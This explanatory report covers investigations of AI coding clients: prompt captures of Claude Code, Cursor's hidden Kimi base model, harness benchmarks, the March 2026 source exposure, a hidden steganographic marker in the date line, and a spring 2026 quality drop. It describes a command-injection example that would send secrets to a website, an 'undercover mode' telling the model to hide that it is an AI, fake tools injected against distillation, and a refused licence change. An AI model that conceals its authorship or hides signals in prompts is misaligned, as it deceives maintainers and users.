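Another Haiku request was part of the approval step. Users could allow commands with a certain beginning, such as `git diff`, and the client used Haiku to identify that beginning in each proposed command and to flag commands that hid something else. One example in the request was a `git diff` command containing a second command that would send a file of secrets to a website. The client asked the user for confirmation if Haiku flagged a command, so in that version, from the summer of 2025, a second model's output helped determine when a user was asked to confirm a command. The session log did not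 show this, and neither would a capture of only the first main-model request.

Zechner then used claude-trace to build a public history of the prompts. He downloaded old versions of Claude Code from npm and sent each one the word "hello". Searching the program files would not have been enough, because the client fills in parts of the prompt when it runs. He also had to remove a check that made old versions exit at startup.

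Between versions 1.0.0 and 1.0.67, Anthropic removed an instruction to explain complicated shell commands to the user and another to clean up temporary files. Zechner suspected that the model had been deleting too much. Anthropic also added an instruction to use the client's own search tool instead of the search command `grep`. Zechner had redefined `grep` on his machine, and Claude kept calling it with options that his version could not handle. The problem mostly went away after the change, but he also repaired his `grep`, so the new instruction may not be the only reason.

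### The model behind Cursor's Composer 2

In March 2026, Cursor launched Composer 2, a coding model, without naming the model it was built on. VentureBeat reported that within hours a developer known as Fynn had routed Cursor's traffic through a local proxy, a program that can record what passes between client and server. A request contained the model identifier `kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. This pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" suggested further training by reinforcement learning.

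The captured identifier was only a label and did not prove which model ran on the server, but both companies confirmed the connection. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, did so within hours, and co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that Cursor should have disclosed it at launch. Moonshot said in a statement of 20 March, quoted by Willison (2026), that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation and that Cursor used it under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also names Kimi K2.5 and says Cursor chose it after internal tests of coding knowledge and other abilities.

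According to Robinson, the base model, Kimi, accounted for about a quarter of the computing power that went into the final Composer 2 model, and Cursor's own training accounted for the rest. Some customers would still want to know that the model was built on Kimi, for reasons of licensing or national policy. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reported that in November Cursor told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk.

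Fynn could identify the base model only because Cursor had not yet blocked this kind of interception for Composer 2 and had given the model a revealing identifier. Cursor had blocked interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and did the same for Composer 2 soon after Fynn's post. If the identifier had been `composer-2`, the same recording would not have revealed the base model, and publishing the client's source would not have done so either.

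### What the captures leave out

The captures cover only the first request of a session in an empty folder, so they can exaggerate a change in size. When Claude Code 2.1.69 moved its tool definitions behind ToolSearch, the first request shrank by almost three quarters, but a model that looked up several tools would have received part of that text later in the session.

The researchers ran each release once, unattended, with default settings. Old releases add another uncertainty, because a client that takes part of its configuration from the maker's server may behave differently in a test than it did for users when it was new.

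Recordings on the user's machine also miss whatever the provider adds on its server. When Claude Code kept refusing to change a project's licence file from one open-source licence to another, Zechner suspected a rule on Anthropic's servers. The model's training could also explain the refusal, and he could not use his recordings to distinguish between the two explanations.

### Whether the client changes the results

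A large instruction stack does not necessarily affect an agent's work much. To measure its effect, researchers have to keep the model fixed, change only the client, and run each client more than once, because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal open-source client that gives the model a single shell tool. Their main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems where repairs are checked with each project's own tests. At the median, switching clients changed the outcome on 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, and so did running the same client again. Switching models changed 26%.

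On the larger set of remaining tasks, which four of the models attempted, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 percentage points on average. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of system prompt and tool definitions with every step, roughly 20 times as many as mini-SWE-agent. The additional text brought no detectable average gain on this measure, which covers only whether a repair passes the tests. Much of the text in these stacks concerns how to communicate with the user, and some of it concerns permissions. Doing either well would do little to raise a client's score on this kind of benchmark.

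Liu and Han also ran Claude Opus 5 in a Claude Code release from a year earlier, and it came within one task of the current version on the 45 hard tasks. That is too few tasks to reliably detect a moderate difference, but the result gives no sign that a year of client revisions made the model much better at these repairs.

Some combinations of client and model did differ. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode solved 8 to 9 percentage points fewer tasks than the other two clients. The likely reason is that OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue when a response reached the maximum length, whereas Claude Code did. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at that limit, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit seemed to help, but the improvement was not statistically significant. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks.

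These findings are a reason for caution about other comparisons. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) tested four models in five clients on 413 issues. With a Qwen model, two of the clients solved almost the same number of issues, but each solved dozens that the other missed. The clients may have different strengths, but some of the difference could be due to chance, since repeated runs of one client also solve different tasks. The 5.6-point lead that Garg reported for Kimi K3 in Cline over OpenCode is similarly hard to interpret without knowing how much Cline's score varies between runs.

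The client matters more when the model has little room for text. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one client with a limit of 20,480 tokens, less than a tenth of what Kimi K2.5 can process at once. One kept the full conversation. The other shortened old tool results as space ran out and intervened when the work stalled or repeated itself. The first produced 43 complete solutions out of 169, and the second produced 72. Claude Code's standing text alone would fill about four fifths of the 20,480 tokens.

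Differences in cost are easier to find, although they also depend on the model. In Liu and Han's experiment, the most expensive client cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. Prompt length did not predict cost well. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent had by far the shortest standing text but used the most tokens, because the model took 141 steps in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of 40 across three clients and two models, while success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points.

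Token use also rose without a matching rise in success across releases of one client, Qwen Code. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the 70% rise in tokens per task that Paixão and colleagues cite. It tested 35 releases, each attempting 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, for 3,500 attempts in all. The first nine releases used about 391,000 tokens per task and the latest about 668,000. The share of tasks solved varied between 23% and 39%, with no significant trend.

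A longer prompt explains only part of the rise. The first request grew by about 8% in these releases, all of which came before the large addition in version 0.21.2, and the newer releases took 18% more turns on average. Together, these increases would add only about 27% if requests stayed the same size from turn to turn. But each turn resends the conversation so far, so additional turns raise the total more than proportionally. Longer tool results can also add to it.

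Because Qwen Code is open source, Ben Sghaier and colleagues could search its code for the cause of an increase in token use. Version 0.1.5 used 52% more tokens than version 0.1.4, released a day earlier, and solved the same share of tasks. The researchers attributed the increase to two pull requests, one that rewrote the search tools and one that changed how the client presented tool output to the model. Both had passed the project's automated tests, which did not measure token use. Users of a closed client could have seen the same increase in their bills but could not have traced it to those two changes.

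## What outsiders found in Claude Code's closed client

Claude Code's source is closed, but every user has a copy of the client, which developers were already reading in 2025. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the original source. Three months later, developers found a hidden marker in a newer release, and the March source did not contain it.

### Reading a compressed program

Anthropic writes Claude Code in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript. Before each release, a build tool called a bundler joins the source files, strips out comments and line breaks, and shortens function names to ones like `Zup`. The program still has to work, so its logic remains, along with its prompts, setting names and web addresses.

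In 2025 the compressed client was an ordinary JavaScript file. Zechner (2025), in *I was 40+ years old when Claude hacked itself*, restored its line breaks with a code formatter. A reader can search such a file for a known sentence from the system prompt, find the function that contains it and follow the calls from there. They can also edit the file and run the altered version.

While Claude Code was still in beta, Anthropic sent a takedown notice to a developer who had tried to reverse-engineer the client, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic sent a takedown notice to a dev*. Anthropic used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that lets copyright owners demand the removal of material from websites. A takedown can remove a reconstructed copy from public view, but anyone with the client can make another.

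By June 2026 the main npm package was only a small wrapper, and the client itself came as a native binary, a program file for one operating system and type of processor. This made the code only slightly harder to read, because the binary still contains JavaScript. *How Claude Code actually works*, a reverse-engineering project, extracts about 3,000 JavaScript modules from each release and searches them for feature switches, server addresses and the labels attached to requests. When the code doesn't answer a question, the project records live traffic through a proxy.

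Reconstruction cannot recover the original names and comments, or any code that the bundler removed because outside users would never run it. The short names that replace the originals also change from one build to the next, so a reader has to find the same function again in every release.

### The exposure of 31 March 2026

When a compressed program crashes, the error message points to a position in the compressed file. Programmers debug it with a source map, which links each position to the matching line of the original source. A source map can also contain the original files in full, and programmers normally leave it out of public releases.

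Anthropic left a source map file in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code. The file was 59.8 MB, according to TechSpot. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reported that security researcher Chaofan Shou found it on npm on 31 March and announced it on X. *Inside Claude Code* dates the release to 30 March. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to a zip archive of the source on Anthropic's own cloud storage. Anyone could therefore download about 1,900 files with some 512,000 lines of TypeScript without breaking into anything.

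Anthropic called the exposure "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it involved no customer data or credentials. The packaging explanation is plausible, because build tools can produce source maps automatically and one missing exclusion rule is enough to put a map in the package. In its statement, Anthropic did not say which step failed. The files were the client's source code, and Notebookcheck notes that the exposure did not affect the model's weights.

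*Inside Claude Code* reports that people had made more than 40,000 forks of the package by the time Anthropic withdrew it. The company then sent takedown requests covering more than 8,100 repositories, according to Heise's *Claude Code Leak*. Some of these requests targeted legitimate forks. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that a developer named Theo received one for his fork of Anthropic's own public repository, which never contained the source. His only change was to a skill file. Boris Cherny, the Anthropic engineer who created Claude Code, said these notices were unintentional and that the company was working with GitHub to fix the problem.

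Programmers also rewrote the client in other programming languages to avoid the takedowns. Heise describes one rewrite, Claw-Code. Another, written in Rust, is cited below as evidence of what the exposed files contained.

### What the source revealed

Much of the discussion concerned four features. Readers could see from the source that the code for each one existed, but often could not tell whether Anthropic used it or why.

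The first finding was that Anthropic could configure the client remotely. The client used GrowthBook, a service for feature flags, which are switches a company can change on its server. *Model-Specific Tuning and A/B Testing*, a chapter of an online book about the exposed source, describes flags for comparing prompt versions and code that only Anthropic's staff could activate. Antunovic reports in *Claude Code Has a Remote Instruction Channel* that the client contacts Anthropic's server at startup and adds the text it receives to the system prompt. It also checks for changed flags about once a minute, so a change can reach a running session. His post also promotes LucidShark, an open-source code-checking tool, as having no such channel.

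Stronger evidence came from a later release, version 2.1.150. Issue 62061 on Claude Code's GitHub page identified a mechanism in it, named `tengu_heron_brook`, that could append text from Anthropic's server to the system prompt. According to *Should Your Company Still Use Claude Code?* (2026), a Claude Code maintainer replied that the team sometimes ran experiments on the system prompt to evaluate quality. He named two settings that turn these experiments off, `DISABLE_GROWTHBOOK` and `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC`.

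Anthropic has therefore confirmed the experiments, but reading the client does not reveal what text a given user received. As hypothetical examples, Antunovic warns that Anthropic could silently change the rules on crediting Claude in commits or widen the agent's access to files. Remote text cannot grant the model new permissions, because the client enforces its permission rules in code, but it can change which actions the model proposes. This matters most to users who have switched off the approval step. Antunovic notes that the client stores the server's startup reply on disk, so users can at least inspect the copy on their own machine.

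The frustration matcher was simpler. It compared what users typed with a list of expressions such as "wtf" and "this sucks". Rahat Chowdhury, a developer who read the code, found that a match only sent `is_negative: true` to Anthropic's analytics and did not alter the agent's behaviour. According to Futurism, Cherny replied that the team used this as one sign of whether people were having a good experience and showed it on a dashboard. This is the best-confirmed of the four findings, since the account from Cherny, the tool's creator, matches the code on both the mechanism and its purpose.

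Alex Kim, who published one of the first analyses of the source code, told Scientific American that matching fixed expressions costs almost nothing, while asking a language model to judge every message would be expensive at Claude Code's scale. The method is also crude, since it could presumably count a user as frustrated for pasting an error log that contains "wtf". Chowdhury also found a more detailed classification of users' moods, but it applied only to Anthropic's employees.

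A third feature, undercover mode, was for Anthropic's staff using Claude Code on public projects. Hacker News commenters quoted its instructions, which told the model never to mention "Claude Code", or that it was an AI, in commit messages or pull requests. The quoted text shows that the mode hid AI authorship as well as protecting internal secrets, though some readers thought it only protected secrets.

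*Claude Code's Undercover Mode* explains that the mode existed only in internal builds because the bundler removed it from the customer version. A source map can still reveal such code because it reproduces the original files. By default, instructions in the customer version had the model do the opposite of undercover mode and credit Claude as co-author, although Antunovic presents the mode as a concern for developers who use Claude Code to commit to open-source projects.

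The motive was probably to keep the names of unreleased models out of public commits, though this is an inference. The source cannot show how many staff contributions were unlabelled. Either way, maintainers who want to know whether an AI wrote a contribution can reasonably complain, because protecting a codename does not require hiding that an AI was involved.

The last feature was a defence against distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Kim (2026), in *The Claude Code Source Leak*, listed "fake tools" among the discoveries, and Apidog, which makes software for API developers, describes the mechanism as injecting fake tools. The aim was probably to make anyone who trains a competing model on recorded Claude Code traffic also train it on tools that do not exist. The code shows that Anthropic built this defence, but not whether it ever spoiled a competitor's training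 data.

### Did the exposure give attackers a plan?

VentureBeat called the leak "a literal blueprint" for competitors that want to build a similar agent. According to Newser's summary, *Anthropic Accidently Leaks Code Behind Its Hit Tool*, the Wall Street Journal also reported that companies might clone the product, and added that hackers had new ways to look for vulnerabilities. The claim about competitors is better supported than the one about hackers.

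Competitors gained working code and a view of features that Anthropic had not announced, including an autonomous mode called KAIROS. A company can patch a flaw, but, as one Hacker News commenter put it, "You can't un-leak a roadmap." Competitors could already study several open-source clients, though. In Liu and Han's comparison, a minimal client fixed about as many bugs as Claude Code, which suggests that copying Claude Code's client would not by itself produce a better agent.

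The exposure gave attackers readable names, comments and a clear division into files, which save a lot of time when looking for a gap in the approval rules. The security company Adversa AI reported a flaw in the permission system soon afterwards. But researchers had already found serious flaws before the exposure, such as the data leak that Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* demonstrated in 2025. Two examples are too few to show whether the exposure increased the rate of discovery.

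The claim that attackers obtained a plan is true of the client but overstates how much was new, since they could already read the compressed program. They still lacked the server's code. Adversa's report shows that defenders used the source as well. The takedowns probably hindered defenders more than attackers, because copyright is a concern for security companies but not for criminals with private copies. The plan also went out of date quickly because Anthropic kept releasing new versions.

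### A marker in the date line

On 30 June 2026, a web developer published *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026), an analysis of one of those newer versions, 2.1.196. He had been inspecting the client on his own machine for privacy reasons and found a function that could alter the line "Today's date is 2026-06-30." in the text the client sends to the model. Another user, LegitMichel777, had described the same function on Reddit, and The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* credits that post with exposing it first.

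The function depended on `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, a setting that directs the client to a different server address. If the user had not set it, or had set it to Anthropic's own address, the client wrote the normal line. With any other address, it made three checks:

- whether the server's name belonged to one of 147 listed domains
- whether the name contained one of 11 keywords, such as "deepseek", "moonshot" or "zhipu", most of them names of Chinese AI companies or their services
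- whether the computer's time zone was Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi.

The domain list contained large Chinese companies and services that appeared to resell access to Claude. Its first entry was `cn`, which matched every address under China's national domain. Anthropic had disguised both lists with base64, which writes data as plain characters, and XOR with the number 91, an operation that can be undone by repeating it. A search of the program for "deepseek" would miss the disguised name, but someone who reads the function can recover it.

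The client encoded the first two results in the apostrophe of "Today's" by choosing among four characters that look almost the same on screen. It encoded the third in the date, writing 2026/06/30 instead of 2026-06-30 for the two Chinese time zones. In the table, the three digits stand for a listed domain, a keyword and a Chinese time zone, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Match in the server's name | Apostrophe | Date with hyphens | Date with slashes |
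|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary apostrophe (U+0027) | 000 | 001 |
| Listed domain | Right single quotation mark (U+2019) | 100 | 101 |
| Keyword | Modifier letter apostrophe (U+02BC) | 010 | 011 |
| Both | Modifier letter prime (U+02B9) | 110 | 111 |

The line can carry three bits, because four apostrophes and two date formats give eight combinations. Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, reproduced the function and ran it with sample settings. It produced 010 for the address `https://api.deepseek.com` and a computer in Berlin, and 111 for `https://deepseek.cn` and the Shanghai time zone.

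Three bits can sort requests into eight groups but cannot identify a person. The code 000 is also ambiguous, because it looks the same as the line from a user who connects directly to Anthropic. But a request that reaches Anthropic also comes with an account, so the company could use the marker to learn something about how that account's traffic was arriving. The same part of the program openly added the user's email address to the context when it was available, which identifies a person far better than the marker does.

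The client sent the marker inside the prompt to whatever server the user had chosen, with no separate copy going to Anthropic. If that server ran DeepSeek's own model and forwarded nothing, only DeepSeek received the marker. If the server was a reseller's gateway that passed the request on to Claude, Anthropic could read the marker. It could therefore be useful for detecting resale even though the client was no longer connecting to Anthropic directly.

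Security researcher Adnane Khan confirmed the finding in versions 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196, according to Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained*. *Should Your Company Still Use Claude Code?* established that the binary Thereallo examined was identical to the one on npm and had a valid Anthropic signature, so nobody had tampered with his copy. Schmalbach found the same logic in the Linux version under different function names.

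None of the outsiders could see Anthropic's server. Antiy's *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*, a report from a Chinese security company, rates the evidence for the client's marking mechanism as moderate to high, but treats the idea that Anthropic used the marker to block users or give them a weaker model as an inference. Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* found no evidence that the marker uploaded files or allowed anyone to run commands. Headlines that called the marker spyware or a backdoor went further than the code supports.

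### Anthropic's explanation and the removal

Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, replied on X that the marker was "an experiment we launched in March", meant to prevent account abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He said the team had since introduced stronger measures and had been meaning to remove this one for a while.

The lists of domains and keywords fit this account. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and a market in resold access has developed to get around the restriction. *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) cites a Washington Post finding that subscriptions costing $100 a month sold for as little as $12. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The keywords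 include all three companies' names.

Shihipar said the next day's release would remove the marker completely, and version 2.1.197 followed on 1 July. Its public changelog did not mention the removal, just as the release notes for 2.1.91 had not mentioned the marker's introduction. Outsiders could check the removal by reading the new client, but Anthropic published no technical report on what its servers had done with the markers or how long the company kept them.

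### The dispute over consent

The critics accepted that Anthropic had reasons to look for resellers, but objected that it had done so without telling users. Issue 72518 on Claude Code's GitHub page called the marker "unacceptable without explicit disclosure and user consent". Thereallo did not consider it malicious, but wrote that hiding a signal in the system prompt "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe". He suggested a documented telemetry field instead.

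Some commenters on Hacker News thought that suggestion was naive, because a dishonest gateway could delete a documented field or replace it with a normal value. The marker was useful only while its targets did not know about it. They also argued that users had already agreed to this kind of collection. Anthropic's privacy policy covers information about "technology on the devices you use to access the Services", and a rough category of server and time zone is less sensitive than the source code that users send with every task.

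Critics replied that ordinary telemetry is identified as such and that users can usually switch it off or block it with a firewall. The marker was part of the prompt, which users must send to get an answer. Penligent notes that Anthropic's documentation does not say whether the setting that disables telemetry also disabled the marker.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the marker would catch the right people. Thereallo argued that a serious adversary could avoid it by renaming a server or changing the computer's time zone, which would leave mostly ordinary developers with unusual set-ups. A Hacker News commenter answered that an adversary could easily avoid one known trick but would find it hard to avoid every new one in every release, and that a single careless employee could give a large operation away. Both points are reasonable, since the marker could catch careless resellers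 while also flagging a company in Shanghai that used its own gateway for security.

Such a company would have been using a supported feature. Anthropic documents how to connect Claude Code to a gateway, and many companies run one to control and record what leaves their network. A general clause in a privacy policy may permit Anthropic to collect the data, but the people who run the gateway cannot learn from it what specifically to look for. Schmalbach proposed that Anthropic state openly that prompts may include routing information, without publishing the lists. The drawback is that this would have alerted resellers to examine their traffic, but it would also have let customers decide whether to accept the practice, which they could not do while it was secret.

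Public opinion was more divided than the headlines. Agentpedia reports that the most popular Reddit thread on the subject had an approval ratio of 0.73, and that its top comment dismissed the alarm. Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code at work, citing "back-door risks" in a memo. Anthropic had accused Alibaba of distillation in June, which gave Alibaba another reason to distance itself from Anthropic, so the ban is not clear evidence of how neutral companies judged the marker.

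The timing also hurt Anthropic. Earlier in June it had apologised for hidden safeguards in its model Claude Fable 5 that affected users developing language models. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), and the company made those safeguards visible. The marker stayed in Claude Code for about three more weeks, until outsiders reported it.

### Why the March source did not show the marker

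Thousands of people had copies of Claude Code's source from 31 March, but nobody reported the marker until the end of June, mostly because of the release dates.

| Version | Date in 2026 | The date line |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.88, the exposed release | 30 or 31 March | Plain |
| 2.1.90 | Between 2.1.88 and 2.1.91 | Plain |
| 2.1.91 | 2 April | Marker present |
| 2.1.196 | 29 June | Marker present |
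| 2.1.197 | 1 July | Release in which Anthropic promised removal |

The evidence for 2.1.88 comes from people who copied the exposed files. Claude Code Cookbook's *Context Construction and System Prompt* reproduces the function that built the date line. That function uses an ordinary apostrophe and does not check the server address. The Rust rewrite, Docs.rs' *ai-agent 0.88.0*, includes a version of the date-formatting function that always uses hyphens and does not check the time zone. Schmalbach separately found a plain date line in 2.1.90 and the new function in 2.1.91. Together, these findings make it very likely that 2.1.88 did not contain the marker, although they cannot rule out a different marker elsewhere in the program.

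Shihipar's statement that the experiment began in March does not quite match the 2 April date. Agentpedia calls the March date unconfirmed and says no source had quoted Anthropic giving it, but The Decoder quotes Shihipar doing so. He may have meant the month in which the team wrote the code, since 2 April is only just after March. Only the timing connects the marker to the exposure, which came days earlier. If work on the marker began in March, the team had probably planned it before the exposure.

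A careful reader of the exposed source would therefore have reached the correct conclusion about 2.1.88, but it would have been out of date within days. Because the client changes so often, comparing each release with the one before is more useful than reading a single version thoroughly. The change in 2.1.91 was easy to see this way because a call to an unfamiliar function had replaced a plain sentence. The exposed source would have made it easier to see where the function fit in the client, but the compressed releases on npm were enough to find it.

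Request interception would probably have missed the marker. Zechner's claude-trace leaves the client connected to Anthropic's own address, and the marker was off for that address. Paixão and colleagues redirected the client to a local server, but the server's name should have matched neither list. Unless their containers used a Chinese time zone, the client would have sent an ordinary date line every time. They also masked dates before comparing releases. To record the marker, they would have needed to know which addresses triggered it, and that information was in the code.

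## Tracing the drop in Claude Code's quality in spring 2026

Users began complaining in early March 2026 that Claude Code had become careless. By 14 April, when Fortune (2026) reported on the backlash, many developers said it ignored instructions, took poor shortcuts and made more mistakes in complex work. Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced the complaints to three changes to the product, not the model. Until then, users had to look for the cause themselves, mostly in their own session logs.

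### What Laurenzo's analysis measured

On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at AMD, filed issue 42796 on Claude Code's GitHub page. The issue drew more than 2,200 reactions within days, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. Her collaborator Ben Vanik posted the full analysis as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). It used Vanik's logs from 30 January to 1 April, which comprised 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 thinking blocks (the text a model produces while reasoning). Claude Opus 4.6 analysed the logs and wrote the report.

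The main measure was how many files the model read per edit, because an agent that has read the tests and the surrounding code is less likely to break something. The analysis also counted how often the model rewrote a whole file instead of changing a few lines, and how often the user had to interrupt it.

| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar | 24 Mar–1 Apr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | Not given |
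| Edits to a file the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | Not given |
| Whole-file rewrites, as a share of all changes | 4.9% | Not given | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

Another measure came from a stop hook, a script that Claude Code runs when the model is about to end its turn. Vanik's script searched the model's last message for phrases such as "should I continue?" and "good stopping point". If it found one, it blocked the stop and told the model to carry on. The report counts 173 blocked stops between 8 and 25 March and none before.

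The zero is weak evidence on its own because Vanik added each phrase after a specific incident, so a hook written in March could not have fired in February. The comparison is valid only if he also searched the older logs for the same phrases, which is unclear from the report. The totals are also inconsistent, since the listed categories add up to 149 violations and the daily counts to 176.

The reading figures are stronger evidence, but their baseline is small. If 72 unread edits were 6.2% of the total, the good period contained only about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 between 8 and 23 March. Vanik's work had also changed. In February, he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a compiler project, and in early March he ran five to ten or more across ten projects. New projects need new files, which alone could raise the share of whole-file writes.

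### Cherny's reply about hidden thinking

The report attributed the drop in quality to the model thinking less. Thinking text had started to disappear from Vanik's logs on 5 March and was gone by 12 March. Each thinking block still had a signature, a string whose length correlated strongly with the length of the text (0.971 across the 7,146 blocks that had both). The report used the signatures to estimate that the median block had shrunk from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February, and to about 600 after the text disappeared.

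Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on 6 April and copied his answer to Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. He called the hiding of the text "a UI-only change" that did not affect how long the model thought. He named two other changes as possible reasons for the shorter thinking. Opus 4.6 had used adaptive thinking, in which the model sets how long it thinks, since 9 February. Anthropic had also lowered the default effort setting in early March.

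Vanik's own dates support Cherny on the hidden text. The estimated thinking length fell by two thirds before any text disappeared and barely changed afterwards, so hiding the text can't have caused the fall. But users had no direct way to check Cherny's statement. Vanik had recorded the server's responses through a proxy and confirmed that thinking text no longer arrived, but the recordings didn't show how much the model had produced. The report asked Anthropic to include a count of thinking tokens in each response, which would have shown the amount without revealing the text.

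The analysis showed that the agent behaved differently in one team's sessions and roughly when this began, but not why, because the model's settings, the client and the team's workload all changed within a few weeks. To separate these possible causes, someone would have had to repeat the same tasks while changing one setting at a time. Laurenzo reported that changing the effort setting had not stopped the shortcuts in her team's earlier testing, but VibeCodeHQ gives no details of those tests.

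Cherny also seems to have been unaware of part of the problem. According to VibeCodeHQ, he replied "Confirmed" when asked if it was true that he knew of no internal changes that could have caused the decline. Anthropic later found a bug that dated from 26 March. After the postmortem, Fortune (2026) reported that users had felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier response.

### The three changes in Anthropic's postmortem

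With each request, Claude Code sends an effort value that influences how long the model thinks. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, the default was high. Some users then waited so long that the interface seemed frozen, so on 4 March the company lowered the default to medium. It announced the change in a dialog inside the product, and users could switch back, but most stayed on medium. Anthropic now calls the change "the wrong tradeoff" and says it reversed it on 7 April.

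That date is right for only some customers. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) records that the default effort level rose on 7 April for Team and Enterprise customers and for those who pay through an API key or a cloud platform. Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) dates the change for Pro and Max subscribers using Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 to the week of 20 April. If one of these subscribers had tested the explanation by comparing sessions from before and after 7 April, both sets would have run at medium effort.

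The bug of 26 March came from an attempt to reduce the processing needed to resume old sessions. Because each request repeats the conversation, Anthropic's servers keep the already processed part in a cache for a while. After a long pause the cache expires, and the next request has to process everything again. Cherny gave a session with 900,000 tokens as an extreme example, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. To shorten that request, the client was supposed to have the server discard older thinking once if the session had been idle for more than an hour.

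Instead, the client repeated the instruction on every turn until the user closed the session. The model kept only its latest block of reasoning, so it had a record of its edits but less and less of the reasoning behind them. If the user sent a message while the model was using tools, it lost the reasoning for the current step as well. Discarding the reasoning also stopped later requests from matching the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some customers used up their usage limits unusually fast. Anthropic released a fix on 10 April.

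Long-idle sessions were normal for some users, though Anthropic described them as a corner case. Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on his machine and estimated that he prompted more in them than in new ones.

The last change was a line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so when Anthropic released the model on 16 April, it added an instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more. The line also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

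The dates allow only a partial match between these three causes and the symptoms Laurenzo reported, although InfoQ wrote that they "align closely". Her data ended on 1 April, so they include less than a week of the caching bug and nothing from the period of the 25-word limit. Most of the fall in files read per edit came before Anthropic had made any of the three changes. The figure dropped from 21.8 in the week of 26 January to 6.3 a week later, and from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the following week. The postmortem does not discuss adaptive thinking, which could explain the second drop but not the first.

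### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had scored slightly lower than high effort and was much faster on most tasks. The company decided the extra speed was worth the lower scores, but it misjudged what users wanted. Mehta (2026), in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, also links higher effort to code that works on the first attempt, although the evidence is observational.

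The caching bug got through several human and automated code reviews, the automated tests and the staff's daily use. It appeared only after an hour of inactivity, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran on the server for Anthropic's staff only. The other changed how the client displayed thinking and happened to suppress the bug in most terminal sessions, even when engineers tested the version that customers had. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

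Anthropic had tried the 25-word limit internally for several weeks and seen no decline in the evaluations it ran, but a broader set of evaluations later showed one.

The changes also overlapped and affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like ordinary variation in feedback. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that publishing the postmortem was constructive but noted that it came about seven weeks after the first change.

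### Which evidence would have exposed each cause

The table shows what an investigator could have learned from each kind of evidence at the time. The entries for session logs and client source are partly inferred from the postmortem's description of the faults.

| Evidence | Lower default effort | Caching bug | 25-word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release notes | Announced | Neither the change nor the fix named | Not named |
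| Session log | Changed behaviour only | Forgetful behaviour, more uncached tokens | Shorter messages only |
| Intercepted request | Effort value | Repeated instruction to discard thinking, but only after an idle hour | The line itself |
| Client source | The default for each plan | The code that repeated the instruction | The line itself |
| Server data | Effort that each user's client sent | Reasoning that reached the model | Length of answers across all users |

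Users could learn of the effort change from the release notes alone. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* reproduces the entry, which lists medium as the new default effort for Opus 4.6 for Max and Team subscribers and includes instructions for changing it. Still, one developer wrote under Cherny's comment that he learned of the new default only after the quality fell, and that he lost about a day of work as a result.

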